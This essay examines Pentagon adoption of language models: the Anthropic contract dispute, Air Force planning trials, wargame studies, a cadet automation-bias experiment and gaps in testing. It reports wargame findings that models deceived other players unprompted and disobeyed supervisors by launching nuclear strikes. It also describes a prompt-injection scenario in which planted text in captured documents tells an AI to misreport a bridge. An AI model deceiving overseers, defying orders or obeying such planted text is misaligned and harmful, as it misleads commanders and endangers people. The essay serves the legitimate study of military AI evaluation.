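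Hegseth and Michael answered that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use their software. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. According to Michael, Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If so, officers understandably disliked the idea, since an enemy could act during the call. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. It argues more generally that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain about software they depend on.

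The Pentagon had some evidence that a model's limits can interfere with an agency's work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version rather than the one made for national security work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

The claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own product is much harder to defend. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to use an emergency law to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes little sense if Claude was dangerous. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Several agencies kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public.

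The appeals court majority disagreed. It rejected the claim of retaliation and found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request for rehearing was still pending then, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic under the second law.

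### What a supplier can know and enforce

Anthropic had little control over Claude once the Pentagon had it. The limits on its use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what users typed, change the model or switch it off, so it could not detect or stop a breach. It had leverage because the Pentagon wanted a new contract and replacing Claude would take work. Trump allowed six months for the replacement, until late August. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

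Michael also admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". The Pentagon had made a similar mistake in the 1970s, when it required every command to use Honeywell's computers. Using several suppliers gives the Pentagon more bargaining power but does not automatically make its decisions safer, because staff who have learned where one model tends to go wrong must learn the next model's weaknesses too. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. However, he was a party to the dispute and gave no figures, and users can prefer a model that is wrong more often.

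The dispute also showed that knowledge of a model is divided between its developer and its military users. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and which failures appeared in its own tests. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before they use it, and only the Pentagon can see how it performs in real operations. An officer deciding how far to trust an answer would benefit from both kinds of knowledge, but secrecy and bad relations keep the two sides from sharing what they know. Carnegie Mellon's researchers had a milder version of this problem in the 1980s, when they wrote software for the *Carl Vinson* without seeing its data.

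Parnas complained that missile defense contractors accepted work they thought unwise because the customer wanted it. Anthropic refused such work and says it lost billions of dollars in business as a result. That makes its warning about autonomous weapons more credible than an ordinary sales claim. The warning could still be wrong, and Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity. Other suppliers now know that refusing can lose them business. The Intercept has reported that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model designed to rarely refuse requests. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting as individuals, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but this time Google kept its contract.

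The government's best legal argument is that Claude is unpredictable. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. If unpredictability is a good reason to keep Claude out of important operations, it is also a reason for caution with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini.

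### The case for speed

The history of military computing gives officials a good argument for moving quickly. Language models change every few months, so a force that acquired them as slowly as NORAD acquired its 427M warning system would always be several generations behind. People also learn what software can and can't do by using it, as Licklider argued in 1969. It is better for staff to do this learning on routine paperwork, such as travel forms, than during a war.

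Competition with China makes the argument more urgent. An unnamed official told Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed" to deploy tools faster than its adversaries could adapt. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". China is a more serious rival than Japan's Fifth Generation project was in the 1980s, because Chinese companies already make strong language models and the Chinese armed forces have published plans for what they call intelligentized warfare. But officials seldom explain how far ahead China's military use is, or which American decisions are now too slow. In a 2024 review of articles by Chinese defense experts, Sam Bresnick of CSET found that many of the experts worried about unreliable AI and poor data in their own forces.

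Faster software also saves less time than its speed suggests. Suppose a staff takes 30 hours to prepare an operation, 10 writing plans and orders and 20 waiting for reconnaissance and approvals. If a language model makes the writing ten times as fast, the total falls to 21 hours, not to three. If officers then spend four hours checking the text for mistakes that look plausible, the total rises to 25. Commanders could save those four hours by skipping the checks, and to outsiders this would look like greater efficiency.

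Stanley has a more practical worry. "AI is getting put into everything," he said in September. "That scares me, mainly because of capacity." The department did not have enough computing power, and Stanley wanted it to choose models of the right size for each job. That requires knowing how well a smaller model does the work, which user counts don't measure.

The case for adopting new models quickly is strongest for office work, where a bad draft may waste an hour and the writer can usually see what is wrong with it. It is weaker for targeting, where a mistake may not be visible on the screen and nobody can undo the result. Hegseth's 30-day goal for new models applied equally to both.

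## What tests of military language models have found, and who runs them

A few trials and experiments bear on whether AI improves military decisions, which log-ins and delivery dates don't show. The Air Force has compared machine-made plans with human ones. Academics have put language models in command of simulated wars and tested whether West Point cadets follow a machine's bad advice.

### The Air Force's planning trials

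In 2025 the Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Developers watched crews of battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and then wrote AI tools to help them. After the first trial, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times as fast with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Each of the next two trials had seven teams of developers, six from companies and one from the host unit.

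| | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons and aircraft to given targets | Plan for varied problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship |
| People alone | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans usable |
| Machines | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's plans usable |

("Usable" stands for the Air Force's phrase "viable and tactically valid".)

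The DASH-2 times come from Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team that ran the trials. Ten plans in eight seconds is about 400 times the human rate. But he also told reporters that some of the machine's plans would not have worked, and that the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives an example: a tool might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather.

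The official account was more favorable. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true if the people also made mistakes, but Henley gave no figure for human accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, though a correction would have raised the figure above 90%. If 70% of 300 solutions are valid, 90 are invalid, and no crew has time to find them all. Checking just ten plans at two minutes each would take an officer 20 minutes, longer than the crew took to write three. The officer could still save time by checking only the first three, which would take six minutes.

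DASH-3 compared people and tools on the quality of their plans as well as on speed, which nobody seems to have done for FRESH or DART. The best tool scored 97% and the people 48%. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, also called the tools "up to 90% faster", which would mean about two minutes per plan instead of under one. He gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the crews under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews normally worked with classified data, but the trial used unclassified approximations.

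People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of documents, including tables of missiles and jammers, and the people often forgot or misremembered the details. Machines have a real advantage in recalling such details, and staffs at war also face unfamiliar problems. But the company behind the 97% tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could process them. An enemy's surprise attack may not leave time for that. The 48% is also a poor guide to how an experienced staff would do on a familiar kind of problem.

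The 97% is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the people as a group. Picking the best tool after seeing the results makes it look better than it is. Suppose seven tools each produce usable plans 85% of the time, and judges examine 20 plans from each. The chance that a given tool gets at least 19 right is about 17.6%, so the chance that at least one of the seven does so is about 74% (1 − 0.824⁷). The Air Force could therefore have reported a tool that was "95% valid" even if none was better than 85%. The published accounts don't give the number of plans judged, so the size of this effect in DASH-3 is unknown, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%.

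The Air Force judged the plans itself. Ohlund's team hadn't written the companies' software, but it was developing the network that such tools would join, so it had an interest in their success. DASH therefore falls somewhere between a demonstration and an operational test. It isn't clear from the accounts whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the organizers saw no hallucinations (false output presented as fact) during DASH-3. Ohlund linked that risk specifically to language models, but the Air Force did not identify the companies or say which of their tools used such models. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so people added effects such as closed airfields by hand. DASH-3 is therefore weak evidence that the developers had fixed the kind of error General Claude described after DASH-2.

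Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was skeptical at first, told Henley that some of the machine's plans were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased trust in the system. An incomplete plan can be a good start if the crew knows what is missing. To find out whether such plans help, evaluators would have to compare the finished plans of crews with and without the tools. DASH-2 ended with such a comparison, but its published results mostly cover the machines' speed and the number of options they produced.

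None of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use, Ohlund said, and writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces could carry out. After another trial in May 2026, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the results validated the potential of human-machine teams, although "the data analysis is ongoing". In July, a Space Force officer led a joint crew in the next DASH. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory, who said that data on the crew's workload showed both services struggling with the same flood of information. Workload is worth measuring, but it doesn't show whether a crew chose a good plan.

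### Language models in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, would break international law when choosing military actions. The models played countries in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. Over many turns they chose actions, including strikes, and Drinkall recorded how often they picked civilian targets, which the law requires forces to distinguish from military ones. Drinkall also measured how much civilian harm the models accepted, using a score based on military planners' casualty estimates.

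All three models broke the rule on civilian targets, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test of only the first answer would have missed much of the problem. The difference between models is just as useful to a buyer, because an armed force that picks a model for its speed may also be accepting more civilian deaths.

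GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and by December 2026 Google had gone from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4. The percentages therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for current models, and Drinkall did not offer them as predictions for versions adapted to military use. Drinkall's method remains useful because anyone with access to a newer model can repeat the tests.

Other researchers have asked whether language models make wars worse. The best-known early study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, played the leaders of fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and that most occasionally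 chose extreme violence, though peaceful actions were more common. The same paper describes a later study in which models deceived others without being told to and disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and in which better reasoning did not remove the danger.

Newer models have done no better in at least one wargame study. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model chose to give way, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in those with a deadline, so a tester who tried only one format would have misjudged it. These models were a year to a year and a half old by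 December 2026.

Rates like 95% are hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same game. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed in important details and could be more aggressive. Human players also take risks in a game that they wouldn't take in real life. And using a model to play a president is different from using it to draft three options for a colonel, who can reject the worst.

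The behavior also depends heavily on instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the design of an earlier wargame with two changes that required no technical skill, and escalation fell substantially. The paper concludes that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature. This is good evidence that the tendency to escalate was less fixed than early results suggested. But a few careless sentences could presumably increase escalation, and hurried staff will not always write their requests carefully. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since extended this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

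### Will cadets follow bad advice?

Finding out whether an officer will throw out the worst option requires testing people. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 529 West Point cadets to take part in an online experiment, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

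Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they saw ten pictures, each for 7 or 10 seconds and partly hidden. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their minds. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and whether to describe the adviser as well tested or still in testing. The main results concern AI advice on the five easier pictures:

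| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful measure of automation bias because it covers only trials in which the advice was wrong. After adjusting for differences in age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was human or machine, which is a sign of appropriate reliance. The public hardly distinguished between well-tested advisers and those still in testing.

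The last row is supposed to measure algorithm aversion, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The numbers don't support this well. The 516 cadet trials appear to include nearly all the easier pictures shown with AI advice, since 236 cadets saw five easier pictures each and about four-ninths of those came with AI advice, which makes 524. Half of the 516 trials, or 258, should have had correct advice, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of these, or 89%. But people who got 77% of the practice pictures right would often have had the right answer already, so they had no reason to switch. In many of the 229 trials, cadets were probably agreeing with the AI, not rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a first answer could look like aversion, but counting agreement as aversion seems to be a more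 serious problem.

Aversion to automation can do as much harm as automation bias. The crew of the *Vincennes*, for example, ignored correct data, though the case has been cited as one in which they ignored a correct identification.

The experiment is a limited guide to war. Half of the advice was wrong, so the cadets had good reason to doubt it, while a crew whose system has been right for six months has much less reason to look closely. The cadets sat alone and had a few seconds to judge a picture, with a tiny amount of course credit at stake. A targeting officer may have a commander waiting and a hundred decisions still to make. The adviser gave a one-word answer, whereas a language model can supply a fluent page of reasons. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which nobody acts because the machine raised no alarm.

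The comparison between cadets and the public also doesn't show that West Point's training made the difference. Cadets had chosen a military career, knew more about AI and took the test three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had made many people familiar with AI's mistakes. An experiment that gave extra training to a randomly chosen half of a group of cadets could show whether the training makes a difference.

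### Why a good test is hard to design

The aircraft experiment had a right answer for every picture, but there is seldom one correct decision in a conflict, so Drinkall looked for clear violations. Testers can also ask several experienced officers to rate military plans without telling them who wrote each one, but if the officers disagree, a 97% score partly reflects which officers did the rating.

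Language models also accept almost any request. Developers had this problem with FRESH's flexible queries in 1988, and it is far worse now that the same program may answer a question about fuel and draft an air tasking order. Good results on fuel questions don't show that the order is sound. Even rewording a question can change the answer.

The most relevant test data are often secret. DASH used unclassified substitutes because getting new software approved for classified networks could take months. One advantage of secrecy is that developers can't train a model on the test questions, but outside researchers also can't check the results. Academics therefore test public models on invented wars, while the armed forces test adapted models on real data, and the two groups can't easily compare results.

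An enemy will look for weaknesses that the tests missed, and exploiting one in a language model can be as simple as planting text. Suppose a model summarizes captured documents, and one contains an instruction for any AI reader to report that a bridge is intact. A person would find the instruction suspicious, but the model might follow it. Researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. An enemy can also practice attacks on a related commercial model, which nobody could do with SAGE. Testers can try known attacks, but a model that resists them may still fail against a new one.

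Testing is also hard because models are replaced so quickly. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a model's plans are bad, testers must check about 300 plans and find no bad ones, as calculated earlier. If an expert needs an hour to judge each plan, that takes 300 hours per model. A new model every three months would require 1,200 hours a year, which is manageable for one kind of task. Fifty kinds of task would require 60,000 hours a year, or about 30 people working full time. Testers could save effort by checking dangerous tasks thoroughly and routine ones, such as travel forms, only lightly. But the Pentagon's goal of putting new models into service within 30 days leaves little time for either kind of check.

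### The Pentagon's testers

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of major weapons for the whole department. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It had 82 civilians and 12 military staff at the time, an official said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's spokesman said the office would return to its legal role as an oversight body and the services would be given more trust.

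A former senior official told DefenseScoop that the memo left out who did the review and why 30 was the right number, and worried about how the cuts would affect AI testing. The official also warned that the cuts could slow current and future programs, which would be almost as bad as skipping critical tests.

GAO examined the results a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The remaining staff said they had more programs than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know. A canceled support contract had cut off their access to test data for about two months. In August 2026 lawmakers protested to Hegseth in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They cited GAO's finding that the testing office's oversight list had shrunk from 265 programs to 173, and complained that its annual public reports had disappeared from its website. In earlier years, the public had learned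 from such reports that DCGS-A did not work. The letter is a political document, but most of its figures come from GAO.

Hegseth's complaint about delay had some basis. GAO had reported in December 2025 that problems found in testing contributed to delays in weapons programs. It proposed bringing testers in earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix. A smaller office could do that for a few programs but will find it harder for 173.

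The effect on language models is less direct. The office mainly oversees weapons programs, and a chatbot on an office network may never have come to its attention. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for AI across the department, and has to promote AI as well as supervise its responsible use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, explains that one of the CDAO's divisions was supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring. Oliverio's (2026) *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* reports that the division had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026.

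GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven planned to monitor the system's output continuously after deployment, while three didn't know whether anyone would. Four had not identified any operational risks. A council meant to discuss such problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. GAO warned that ten projects out of at least 378 can't represent the whole department, and the survey took place in summer 2025, before GenAI.mil opened. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage.

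The January 2026 strategy directed the department to measure how new AI affects missions, which user counts don't show. But according to GAO, it also redefined responsible AI to mean using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Removing those limits may make a model more useful to a commander, but it doesn't make the model's answers more accurate.

### Suppliers who test their own products

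The Pentagon has few official testers, so it depends heavily on what suppliers tell it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their models at length before release and understand them better than anyone else does. But much of their published safety testing concerns whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computers, rather than how well it performs military tasks such as planning a river crossing.

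In February 2024 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to develop a way of testing language models for military use. That November the company announced Defense Llama, its military version of Meta's model, and the following March it won the lead role in Thunderforge. Scale AI's experience in building models probably helped it design tests, but it was helping to design them for a market in which it also competed.

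The marketing for Defense Llama shows why an outside examiner is useful. One advertisement featured a sample question about which guided bombs to use on a reinforced concrete building while limiting damage nearby. Targeting experts interviewed by The Intercept criticized both the question and the answer, even though the company had been free to choose any example.

### Which is riskier, haste or delay?

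Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, wrote *Mind the Gap* in 2024 with the institute's Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. *Mind the Gap* argues that the debate about dangerous AI has concentrated on hypothetical weapons of mass destruction and neglected how armed forces already use AI, especially for intelligence and targeting. Commercial models are trained on huge datasets that nobody has fully checked, including personal information, and they give an enemy new ways to attack the military systems connected to them. The paper concludes that armed forces may need to keep their AI separate from commercial models.

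In a 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West added that AI companies had replaced established safety engineering with looser tests of their own. For a nuclear plant or an aircraft, somebody first sets an acceptable level of risk, and engineers then have to show that the system meets it. Nobody has agreed on such a level for language models, so no test result counts as a failure. The same is true of DASH, because the Air Force reported 97% and 48% but did not say beforehand what percentage would be good enough for use in combat.

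The critics' proposal to separate military models from commercial ones is harder to defend. A model trained only on vetted military data would probably be much less capable, and an armed force that relied on it could still make terrible mistakes. The critics have good evidence that commercial models are unreliable, but less evidence on how these models compare with the tired and overloaded staffs they would assist. If fewer than half of a crew's plans are usable under pressure, excluding the models also carries risks.

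In 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Matthew Strohmeyer, who had run the Pentagon's first language model trials, argued for faster adoption. They said the modern headquarters still follows a pattern from Napoleon's time and has become large, slow and easy for missiles and drones to find. They argued that a small staff with AI agents could move more often and consider more options. They also saw risk in delay, because soldiers die when a headquarters is destroyed or reacts too late.

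That is a serious argument. It requires the agents' advice to be good enough, not perfect, but a smaller staff has fewer people to check that advice. If 50 officers replace 500 and the software then fails or the enemy jams it, the other 450 will no longer be there to do the work by hand.

Better tests would help both sides, and some would cost little. The Air Force could repeat DASH-3 with experienced crews and familiar problems, let half the crews use the tools, and have outside officers rate the final plans without knowing which crews had used them. It could also insert a few wrong recommendations to see whether the crews catch them. It already has the laboratory, the software and the volunteers, and the 2025 trials took only weeks.
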